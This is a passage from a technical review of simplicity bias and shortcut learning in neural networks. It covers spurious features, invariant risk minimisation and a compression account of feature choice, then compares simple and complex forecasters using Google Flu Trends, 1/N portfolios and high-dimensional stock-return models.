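The networks preferred the simple feature even when it was less accurate. Shah and colleagues added noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and left the complex features perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and scored 94–95% on new cases from the training distribution, so simplicity bias lowered accuracy even without a shift. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which fits the network to deliberately disturbed inputs, removed the bias.

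These datasets show which feature a network picks, but they give no reason why the simple feature should be the unreliable one. If the photographs had become misleading instead of the digits, a network that ignored the photographs would have been the robust one. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that shortcuts in real data tend to be simple.

Later work has narrowed the finding. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They define it and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that networks do not entirely ignore complex features when the simple ones predict the label only for some subgroups. It also cites evidence that networks misled by a shortcut still contain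 the useful features, which retraining only the last layer can recover. For the joined digits and photographs, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a method that does find networks that use the photographs.

### Larger models and rare groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, asked how the size of a model affects its use of shortcuts. They gave each group the same total weight in training, so that the 56 waterbirds on land counted as much as the thousands of landbirds on land. As they increased the size of the model, average accuracy improved but accuracy in the worst group fell. On CelebA, the smallest network got 74.4% right in its worst group, while networks large enough to fit every training image got less than 40%. On Waterbirds, the best small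 model reached 73.4% and the best very large model reached 57.6%.

Their explanation is that a large model can memorise individual cases, and that training favours the fit that needs the least memorising. In one of their simulations, 2,700 of 3,000 training cases agreed with a nearly noiseless shortcut and 300 contradicted it. The true features were so noisy that the best rule based on them would be wrong about 16% of the time. A large model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the 300 exceptions, compared with about 480 cases if it uses the true features. A small model can't memorise 300 cases, and because those cases carry half the total weight, it has to find a rule that works for them too.

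In a linear version of the problem, Sagawa and colleagues prove that memorising cases increases the sum of squared weights. Ge and colleagues used the same sum to measure complexity in the circle experiment, where the true rule had smaller weights than its rivals. In Sagawa and colleagues' problem, the shortcut has the smaller weights.

The result depends on the make-up of the training data. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups in the simulation equal in size, the shortcut had 1,500 exceptions, and larger models did better in the worst group than small ones. They then balanced the real datasets by discarding images at random until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. Larger models now did better on average and in the worst group. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining 3.4% got 84.9% right in its worst group, against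 74.4% for the small network trained on all the images. The two had almost the same average accuracy. Smaller models also had no advantage when the rare groups got no extra weight, because models of every size did badly on them.

### Training models to disagree

Both of these remedies, the extra weight and the discarding, require someone to know the shortcut in advance. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, tried to do without that knowledge during training. They trained many models at once on the same data and penalised any two that relied on the same features. If $g_i$ is the output of model $i$ and $h_k$ is training case $k$, they minimised

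$$\sum_i \text{loss}_i + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h_k).$$

The gradient $\nabla g_i(h_k)$ gives how strongly the output of model $i$ responds to a small change in each input. The product of two gradients is large when both models respond to the same inputs in the same way, so the penalty pushes the models to rely on different parts of the image.

Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four small pictures, one from each of four collections. In training, each picture predicted the label. In the test, they randomised all but one of the pictures to see what a model had learned. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each set.

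| The one informative picture | Digit (MNIST) | House number (SVHN) | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Photograph (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, standard training | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

With standard training, all 32 models used the digit and did no better than chance on the other pictures. With the penalty, some models learned each of those pictures, though not quite as well as a model that had nothing else to learn from.

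The gains on more natural images were small. In one dataset, the training photographs show activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%, and two existing penalties reached 67.0%. On PACS, which tests recognition of objects in an unfamiliar visual style, the best model improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average. Teney and colleagues picked the best model by looking at the test results. In practice, the user would need other information from outside the training distribution to pick it, such as a few labelled cases from the new setting. An addendum from September 2022 mentions an extension that needs fewer models.

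### Counting the bits

In all these experiments the amount of training data was more or less fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it determines which feature a network uses. They treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels to someone who already has the inputs, in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then uses it to encode the labels. A label to which the rule gave probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a coin toss costs one bit. Leaving out the bits that even the best possible rule would need, the expected total for a rule $p$ and $N$ training cases is

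$$\text{total cost} = L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the description length of the rule, and $D(p)$ is the number of excess bits per case from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities in the training distribution. The first term is counted once and the second for every case, so with enough cases, a longer but more accurate rule gives a smaller total.

Suppose three rules are available. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.2 bits per case. A robust rule takes 1,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.05 bits per case. A third rule exploits every cue specific to the training environments, such as each photographer's style. It takes 10,000 bits and has no excess loss.

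| Training cases | Shortcut | Robust rule | Environment-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300** | 1,050 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | **1,300** | **1,300** | 10,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,100 | **3,500** | 10,000 |
| 180,000 | 36,100 | **10,000** | **10,000** |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 | 51,000 | **10,000** |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.15 bits per case, so their totals are equal at $N = 900/0.15 = 6{,}000$. The environment-specific rule takes 9,000 more bits than the robust one and saves a further 0.05 bits per case, so those totals are equal at $N = 9{,}000/0.05 = 180{,}000$. The robust rule needs the fewest bits in total only between these two sizes. Below 6,000 cases the learner picks the shortcut, which is too simple, and above 180,000 it picks the environment-specific rule, which is too complex. Both of these rules do well in training and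 fail when the environment changes.

The range can also shift or disappear. If the shortcut were more accurate in training, at 0.1 excess bits, the robust rule would need 18,000 cases to overtake it. If the robust rule took 9,000 bits to describe, it would never have the lowest total in bits. In the original coloured digits, colour is simpler than shape and also more accurate in training, so no amount of similar data would give a rule based on shape alone a lower total than one based on colour.

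The earlier objection that simplicity depends on the description language applies here too. Marty and colleagues meet it by measuring $L(p)$ with the learner itself. They train the network on growing amounts of data in which only one feature is informative, and add up how much worse its predictions are at each stage than the final network's. A feature that the network learns from few examples therefore has a short description. They suggest that pretraining on varied data helps because it shortens the description of the robust rule before the task begins.

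### Digits, colours and watermarks

To test the account, Marty and colleagues extended the coloured digits. Each image came from one of two environments, in which the colours had opposite meanings. In their first scenario, the digit always gave the right label and colour gave it 75% of the time, because three-quarters of the images came from the same environment. A colour rule then needs about 0.81 excess bits per case. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, and those trained on more used the digit.

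In the second scenario, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each image also had a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at its right edge, and each environment had its own 50 watermark patterns. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could recognise the environment, work out what the colour meant there and get every label right. As the number of training images grew, the networks at first relied more on the digit, but beyond a moderate number they shifted to the watermark and became less robust.

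Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. For each variant, they compared the dataset size at which the theory predicts a change of rule with the size at which the networks changed the feature they relied on. The two sizes agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the theory under the conditions tested, but the images were only partly real, the networks had just two hidden layers, and the competing rules used cleanly separable features. Even here, the networks moved gradually from one feature to the next, while the theory predicts a sudden switch. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks, with many overlapping and partly reliable features, to produce mixtures without a single dominant feature. The calculation also requires a list of the candidate features, which someone worried about an unknown shortcut does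 not have.

### Keeping only what holds everywhere

A different remedy uses the fact that shortcuts often vary in strength from one source of data to another. Perhaps 80% of cow pictures from one country show green pasture and 90% of those from another, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. Mixing the two sets destroys this clue. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping them apart and looking for a representation of the input on which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. They call this invariant risk minimisation. Their practical version minimises

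$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w f) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right],$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the loss of predictor $f$ in environment $e$. Multiplying $f$ by a number $w$ slightly above 1 makes all its predictions a little more confident. If that would lower the loss in some environment, $f$ is underconfident there and pays a penalty, and the same goes for overconfidence.

For the coloured digits, a predictor based on colour should be 80% confident in the first training set and 90% in the second, so it incurs a penalty with either confidence level. A predictor based on shape should be 75% confident in both, so it can avoid the penalty. With this method, the network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the reversed colours. With standard training, it scored 87.4% and 17.1%.

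Critics soon showed that this success depended heavily on the set-up. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a model with stable features and features that vary between environments. If the features combine linearly, invariant risk minimization finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than varying features, and otherwise it relies on the varying ones. If they combine nonlinearly, the researchers prove that a predictor can score almost perfectly on the method's own objective and still behave like a conventionally trained one on test data that differ enough from the training data.

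*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows invariant risk minimization failing on a problem with two one-bit inputs, which stand for the shape and colour of a digit. Shape was right 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% in the two training environments. When colour was wrong 90% of the time after training, the squared loss was 0.18 for the ideal version of the method, 0.28 for standard training and 0.38 for the practical version. The practical version's penalty imposes only one condition per environment, which a predictor that mixes shape and colour can satisfy. All three predictors still classified every case by its shape, so their accuracy did not suffer and their losses differed only because their confidence did. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports that the method did no better than standard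 training on another version of the coloured digits.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) got more favourable results in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, where they applied the practical version of invariant risk minimisation to book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts by inserting words that depended on the label, inserting words that shared a hidden cause with it, or selecting texts in which some feature happened to agree with it. They varied the shortcut's strength between two training environments and reversed its relationship with the label in the test data. Invariant risk minimisation beat standard training in all nine combinations of text and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data.

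That trade-off is worthwhile only if the shortcut fails often enough in use. For film plots with inserted label words, the method lost 2.2 points on ordinary cases and gained 58.1 on inverted ones, so it helps overall if more than about 4% of cases are inverted. For the selected news articles, it lost 4.5 points and gained 8.0, which raises the threshold to 36%.

Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. They sampled the texts so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. Accuracy on the hardest pair, attorneys and paralegals, rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

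Actors' names in film reviews were a harder shortcut to remove without losing accuracy elsewhere, perhaps because the names already carried meaning from pretraining. A strong penalty raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.1% on reviews with a misleading name, but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.6% on the original reviews.

These experiments used a fixed pretrained language model and trained only a linear layer on top, with one main shortcut and two environments. Those conditions are close to the ones in which Rosenfeld and colleagues expect the method to work. The evidence is weaker when the differences between data sources occur naturally. Grunenwald and colleagues cite WILDS, a large benchmark of real shifts, in which the method had no consistent advantage over standard training. They also cite a study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the method helped little when the environments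 were ordinary genres of text and more when researchers had built the environments to differ in a known bias. A user therefore needs either some idea of the shortcut before training or data sources in which its strength happens to vary.

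## Flu forecasts from web searches against last week's number

The flu data already contained a shortcut, whereas researchers planted the ones in the coloured digits and the pasted birds. Flu is common in winter, so any search term used mostly in winter rises and falls with it, even if the term has nothing to do with illness. This affected Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate US flu levels from web searches. Over its lifetime, it was less accurate on average than simply repeating last week's official figure.

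### 45 search terms out of 50 million

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, one to two weeks late. Google can count searches within about a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) described how Google used searches to estimate the figure before the CDC published it.

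They took the 50 million most common search queries and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches in a region. They then tested every query by itself, measuring how closely its share followed the CDC figure in nine regions on weeks held out from the fit. After ranking the queries by average correlation, they added up the shares of the top ones and found that a sum of 45 queries matched held-out data best. The final model was

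$$\operatorname{logit} I(t) = \alpha \operatorname{logit} Q(t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $I(t)$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness in week $t$, $Q(t)$ is the combined share of the 45 queries, $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The correlation with the CDC figures averaged 0.90 on the 2003–2007 data used for fitting and 0.97 on 42 later weeks.

By parameter count, this predictor is very simple, because $\alpha$ is the same for all regions. But describing it also means specifying which 45 of 50 million queries it uses, which takes about 965 bits, and Google chose those queries using only 128 weeks of data from each region. "Repeat last week's number" takes almost no bits to describe and needs no fitting.

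### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with the official record. At the peak of the first wave, 2.7% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, but Google's estimate was 1.5%. The model detected only about 3% of the wave's illness above the usual seasonal level. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a joint study by Google and the CDC, found a correlation of only 0.29 between the estimates and the official record for that wave. The correlation recovered to 0.92 in the autumn wave, but the estimates were still much too low.

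Google replaced the model in September 2009 with one that used about 160 queries. The new model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the first wave, but its training data included that wave, so this measures only how well it fitted data it was trained on. From August 2011 to September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022, *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*). At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated 10.6% when the CDC figure was 6.1%. Even so, Olson and colleagues found that it explained 90% of the week-to-week variation in that season. Correlation is a poor measure here because estimates that are always double the true figure still rise and fall at the right times. Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

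Several problems affected the estimates in different ways. One was that the 2009 outbreak came at an unusual time of year. The CDC had published no figures outside the flu season, so Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the model only to flu-season weeks. Its estimates for the summer of 2009 were therefore extrapolations.

Google's method of selecting queries made this worse. "High school basketball" ranked among the top 100 queries and "oscar nominations" was 81st, because both are popular in flu season. The final 45 queries were all about illness, but about three-quarters of their search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia, other diseases such as strep throat, and antibiotics. These searches rise and fall with flu in winter, but not necessarily in summer. Testing on another winter can't reveal this weakness, because the association holds every winter.

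People also changed what they searched for, which is concept shift. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to follow the CDC figures during the pandemic, while searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the expected level. Forecasts can also overestimate flu when news reports lead healthy people to search, as Ginsberg and colleagues warned in the original paper.

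Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes to the search engine could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. They are a more plausible cause of two years of overestimates than a brief news scare, but outsiders couldn't measure their effect because Google never published the full list of queries.

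### Repeating last week's number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with the last-value rule, which predicts that this week's percentage of flu-related visits will equal last week's. They used every week for which Google's estimates exist, from 18 March 2007 to 9 August 2015, and took each estimate from the version in use at the time. On average, the last-value rule was off by 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38 (mean absolute error).

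That comparison used the CDC's final figures, which a forecaster wouldn't have had at the time because the CDC revises its reports. With the figures as first released, the errors were 0.27 for the last-value rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression on last week's number, refitted every week, had the lowest error, 0.24. For scale, flu-related visits averaged 1.94% in those weeks.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues conclude that complex methods do best in stable situations such as board games, and that simple rules tend to do better when the future can differ from the past in unpredictable ways. They call this the unstable-world principle. A rule with no fitted parameters has no variance, and a rule that ignores old data can't be misled by patterns that have ended. They cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex forecasting methods had 27% more error on average than simple ones. They also describe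 a rule that predicts which past customers will buy again by counting anyone who has bought nothing for nine months as lost. The rule was wrong for 23% of an airline's customers and 17% of a clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model was wrong for 27% and 25%.

### Simplicity or fresh data?

One weakness of the flu comparison is that the last-value rule received a new official figure every week, while Google's model used only search data and its coefficients stayed fixed between revisions. Castle (2021) argues in a *Commentary* on the paper that the rule won because it adapts, not because it is simple.

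Suppose weekly figures vary independently around a constant level with variance $\sigma^2$, and the level then jumps by $\delta$. A model fitted to the old data keeps predicting the old level, so its expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \delta^2$ every week until someone refits it. The last-value rule misses the jump once. After that, its error is the difference between two weekly figures, so its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. It is therefore more accurate than the fitted model only if the jump is larger than $\sigma$.

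A predictor can be as simple as the last-value rule without adapting to recent changes. One example is a rule that always predicts the long-run average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested another, which repeats the figure from the same week a year earlier. It also has no fitted parameters, but its error was 0.73, nearly four times that of the last-value rule and almost twice Google's. This supports Castle's explanation.

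Castle adds that the last-value rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, last week's number is always half of this week's. In their *Reply to commentaries* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a version that also adds the latest weekly change, so that 100 cases followed by 200 gives a prediction of 300. If cases double again to 400, this prediction is a quarter too low, while the original rule's is half too low. On the flu data, the new version had a slightly lower mean absolute error than the original rule but a higher average percentage error.

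A fairer test of web searches also gives the model the official figures. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, built a linear model with past CDC figures and 100 individual search terms as inputs. They refitted it every week to the previous two years of data, with a penalty that set most coefficients to zero and left an average of 14 search terms in use. The table gives mean absolute errors divided by that of the last-value rule, so a number below 1 means a smaller error than the rule's.

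| | All weeks, March 2009 – July 2015 | 2009 pandemic | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 1.83 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 3.28 | 5.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Last three CDC figures, refitted weekly | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| The same plus Google Flu Trends | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| ARGO | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

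ARGO beat the last-value rule in every season, and its overall error was about a third lower. It has far more inputs than the last-value rule and more fitted coefficients than Google's model, so complexity did not cause Google's poor estimates. Refitting on official figures alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from adding seasonal patterns and letting the weight of each search term change. When searches surged in the 2012–13 season, ARGO missed the peak by one week and Google Flu Trends by about four.

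The table also shows that Google's poor average comes mainly from two seasons. In the last two seasons, it was more accurate than the last-value rule. Its good result for the 2009 pandemic is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the estimates probably come from the revised model, which Google had fitted to part of that outbreak. ARGO also had an advantage, because Yang and colleagues designed it after Google's failures were known and ran it on past seasons, although they gave it only the CDC figures available before each week.

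### When both predictors have the same data

Older work on simple rules avoids the problem of unequal information. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared ordinary regression, which fits a weight for each input, with a rule that puts all inputs on the same scale and adds them with equal weights. For the grades of 90 psychology students, predicted from ten inputs, the equal-weight rule had a correlation of 0.60 with the outcome, and regression had 0.57 on held-out students. For teachers' later ratings of students, the figures were 0.48 and 0.38. Regression did better when there were more data. In a study of 861 psychiatric patients with 11 test scores each, it had a correlation of 0.46 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. Dawes estimates that regression becomes the better method at about 15 or 20 cases per input.

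Equal weights do so well because the exact weights matter little once their signs are right. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the sums $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, and a positive correlation between $X$ and $Y$ raises that number. Estimating the weights from a small sample can therefore add more error than ignoring the real differences between them. But someone must still choose the right inputs and know the direction of each effect. These tests also used held-out people from the same groups, so they are evidence that equal weights reduce variance when the data don't shift, but not that they resist a shift.

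*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) extended the argument to distribution shifts. On ten randomly selected datasets, a simple linear classifier achieved 85% to 100% of the best published method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. Hand argues that the last few per cent come from fine details of the training distribution, which are less likely to persist than its main features. If so, drift should remove a complex predictor's advantage first. Later research on stock returns formalizes this trade-off.

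The percentages sometimes make the linear classifier look better than it was. On a dataset of image segments, it achieved 91% of the possible improvement but misclassified 8.3% of cases, about six times the best method's 1.4%. With an advantage that large, the best method could remain more accurate even if new cases differed considerably from the training data.

Hand's evidence of drift came from a British bank's personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear rule and a decision tree to 2,500 early customers, then used both to predict which of the first 60,000 customers would default. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. Because the loans ran for two years, the bank would have had complete outcomes for the training customers only at about that point, so the tree would have lost much of its advantage before anyone could use it.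 Hand reports that the tree's lead shrank, not that the linear rule overtook it. Stine wrote in a published *Comment* that he had expected more examples of complex models failing. In his *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted that complex classifiers had made real progress in reading handwritten zip codes, where the distributions probably change little.

### The US forecasting hub

Teams now compete publicly under equal conditions in the CDC's FluSight hub. They predict weekly hospital admissions for flu up to three weeks ahead, which is harder than estimating the current week. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* counts 26 teams in the 2022–23 season and 30 in 2024–25. According to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*, 38 models had enough forecasts in 2024–25 for the CDC to evaluate them.

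Each forecast consists of ranges with stated probabilities, such as a range that should contain the outcome half the time. Wide ranges and outcomes that fall outside them raise the score. A model's relative score is its average score divided by that of a baseline that predicts no change, and a value below 1 means the model beat the baseline.

AI forecasts have had mixed results. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* describes Influpaint, a model that generates the coming weeks of an epidemic much as image generators fill in the missing part of a picture. In 2022–23 it came tenth of 17 on the relative score, and its 50% ranges contained the outcome only 36% of the time. After changes to the training data and the algorithm, it was among the top models in 2024–25. That ranking compares it with other teams' models and doesn't show by how much it beat the no-change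 baseline.

*A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* compares the last-value rule with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that predicts from recent values and recent errors, for the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. When trained only on the original hospital data, ARIMA had errors at least 21% larger than the rule's. When trained on a larger, augmented dataset, it had errors 11% to 22% smaller than the rule's.

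## Stock returns in changing markets

Returns are hard to forecast because they are so noisy that decades of data provide little information about any one asset, and because their relation to the predictors changes. A simple rule can therefore outperform a complex one because it requires little estimation or because it depends less on old data. Investment studies don't always separate these two reasons.

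### Dividing the money equally

Harry Markowitz worked out in 1952 how to divide money among $N$ assets for an investor who wants a high average return and a low variance. Let $\mu$ be the list of the assets' expected returns in excess of the return on a safe asset, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of their variances and covariances. The best shares are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. In practice, the investor has to estimate both $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from past returns. The simple alternative is to put $1/N$ of the money in each asset, which requires no estimates.

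DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, found that none of 14 models of portfolio choice was consistently better than equal division across seven datasets. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), describes the design and results in detail. Each month, the researchers estimated the models' inputs from the previous 120 months, chose the share of the portfolio to put in each asset, and recorded the return in the following month. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's method and equal division on three of the datasets.

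| | Markowitz, fitted to the whole period in hindsight | Markowitz, fitted to the previous 120 months | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The first column shows that much better portfolios than equal division existed, and the second that past returns were a poor guide to them.

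The method fails because it turns small errors in the estimates into huge errors in the share of money it puts in each asset. DeMiguel and colleagues give an example with two assets that have the same expected return (8% a year), the same volatility (20%) and a correlation of 0.99. The best division is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula puts 635% of the money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. An error of this size is ordinary, since with ten years of data, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.9 percentage points between the two estimated returns. On real industry data, the best shares in hindsight ranged from −322% to 145%, while the estimated ones ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to 970,000%. Shares become this extreme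 when the raw shares sum to nearly zero, because the method divides by that sum to make them add up to 100%.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the method would need. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the expected returns, Markowitz's method beats equal division on average when the number of months $M$ satisfies

$$M > \frac{N}{S_*^2 - S_e^2},$$

where $S_*$ is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best portfolio and $S_e$ is that of equal division. For 25 assets with $S_* = 0.2$ and $S_e = 0.1$, this comes to 833 months, or 69 years. When the covariances are unknown too, and the other values are typical of the US stock market, the method needs about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50.

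This calculation assumes that returns always come from the same distribution. Equal division can therefore outperform optimised portfolios without any distribution shift, for the same reason that Dawes's equal weights beat regression on small samples. The optimised portfolio with the best Sharpe ratios was itself a simplified version that ignored expected returns and ruled out negative shares. Gelmini and Uberti (2024) later replicated the study and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*.

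### Twelve thousand features and twelve months of data

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) take the opposite view in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They argue that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. Their task was to predict next month's US stock market return and invest in proportion to the forecast. They turned 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, inflation and the previous month's return, into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the predictors. They then fitted a linear model to these features using as little as 12 months of data. They report that accuracy and Sharpe ratios generally rose with the number of parameters, even with almost no penalty on large coefficients. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, they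 report the same effect for international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates.

The argument for complexity is that nobody knows the true formula for expected returns, so a small model almost certainly has the wrong form, and adding features brings it closer to the right one. Extra parameters do increase variance, as the classical objection holds, but only until there are as many features as months. At that point, a single set of coefficients reproduces every past return, noise included, and these coefficients are usually enormous. With more features than months, infinitely many sets fit the past returns exactly, and the fitting method selects the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Each added feature allows the same fit with smaller coefficients, so the forecasts become less erratic. This effect is called implicit shrinkage because it works like a penalty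 on large coefficients, although the fitting method doesn't include one.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, give a formula for a simplified case in which the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. With $P$ features, $T$ months and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the forecast is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P/T - 1} \qquad \text{for } P > T.$$

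With 12 months of data, the variance is $2\sigma^2$ for 18 features, $0.1\sigma^2$ for 132 and $0.001\sigma^2$ for 12,000. The error therefore peaks where $P = T$ and falls again as more features are added, which is called double descent. Statisticians use the term benign overfitting when a model fits its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts well.

### What the complex forecast consists of

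Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that a model can learn much about the stock market from 12 months of data. When a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the training returns, and the weights depend on how similar each past month's features are to the current ones. With thousands of random sines and cosines, the similarity of two months is close to $\exp(-2d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between their 15 original predictors. This similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at 1 and almost zero at 2.

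Most of the predictors change slowly, so the months most similar to the present are usually the latest ones. The forecast is therefore high after recent gains and low after recent losses, and trading on it is a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, months resemble each other less, the weights on past returns shrink, and the strategy invests less. Nagel built a simple rule with these two properties by giving the past 12 monthly returns linearly declining weights and dividing the result by the predictors' variance. The rule performed about as well as the complex model and accounted for most of the model's abnormal return, the part that exposure to the market does not explain.

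To test whether the complex model had learned from its data that momentum was profitable, Nagel altered the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from the data would have traded against momentum, but the complex model kept trading on momentum and had negative abnormal returns. In another test, Nagel replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were equally persistent and volatile but lacked most of the originals' information about returns, and the abnormal returns hardly changed.

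The 12,000-parameter model is therefore close to a simple rule in effective complexity. Twelve months of data barely constrain its parameters, and its form determines what they leave open. The resulting rule suited the US market for much of the twentieth century. Nagel notes that with a very long training period, the same method would search decades of history for months like the present one and average the returns that followed, as its designers intended.

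### When there is nothing to learn

Guo and colleagues trace the results to an even simpler rule. They added an intercept, a constant term that Kelly and colleagues left out, and compared the complex model with the plain average of the previous 12 monthly returns. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios.

| | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
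| Investing in proportion to the 12-month average | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 12,000 features, no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The complex model did well when the 12-month average did, and both fell behind the market after 1975. This looks like concept shift, since recent returns stopped being useful for predicting the next one. Over the whole period, the complex model's squared error was about 1% larger than that of the average.

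When Guo and colleagues used the data to set the penalty, their method selected the largest available value in 48% of months. The median effective number of parameters was about 2.5, out of 12,000. They then replaced the features with blocks of features from other, randomly chosen periods, which can't contain information about the returns being predicted. The real features did no better than the replacements.

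Their most important point is that an error curve that falls with complexity is no evidence that the model has found anything. Suppose the features contain no information about returns. The best forecast is then the average past return, and its expected squared error is close to $\sigma^2$. The complex model's error is about $\sigma^2$ plus the variance given above, so it still falls steadily toward $\sigma^2$ as features are added beyond $P = T$. The curve would have to fall below the error of the simple average to be evidence of predictive value, and here it did not.

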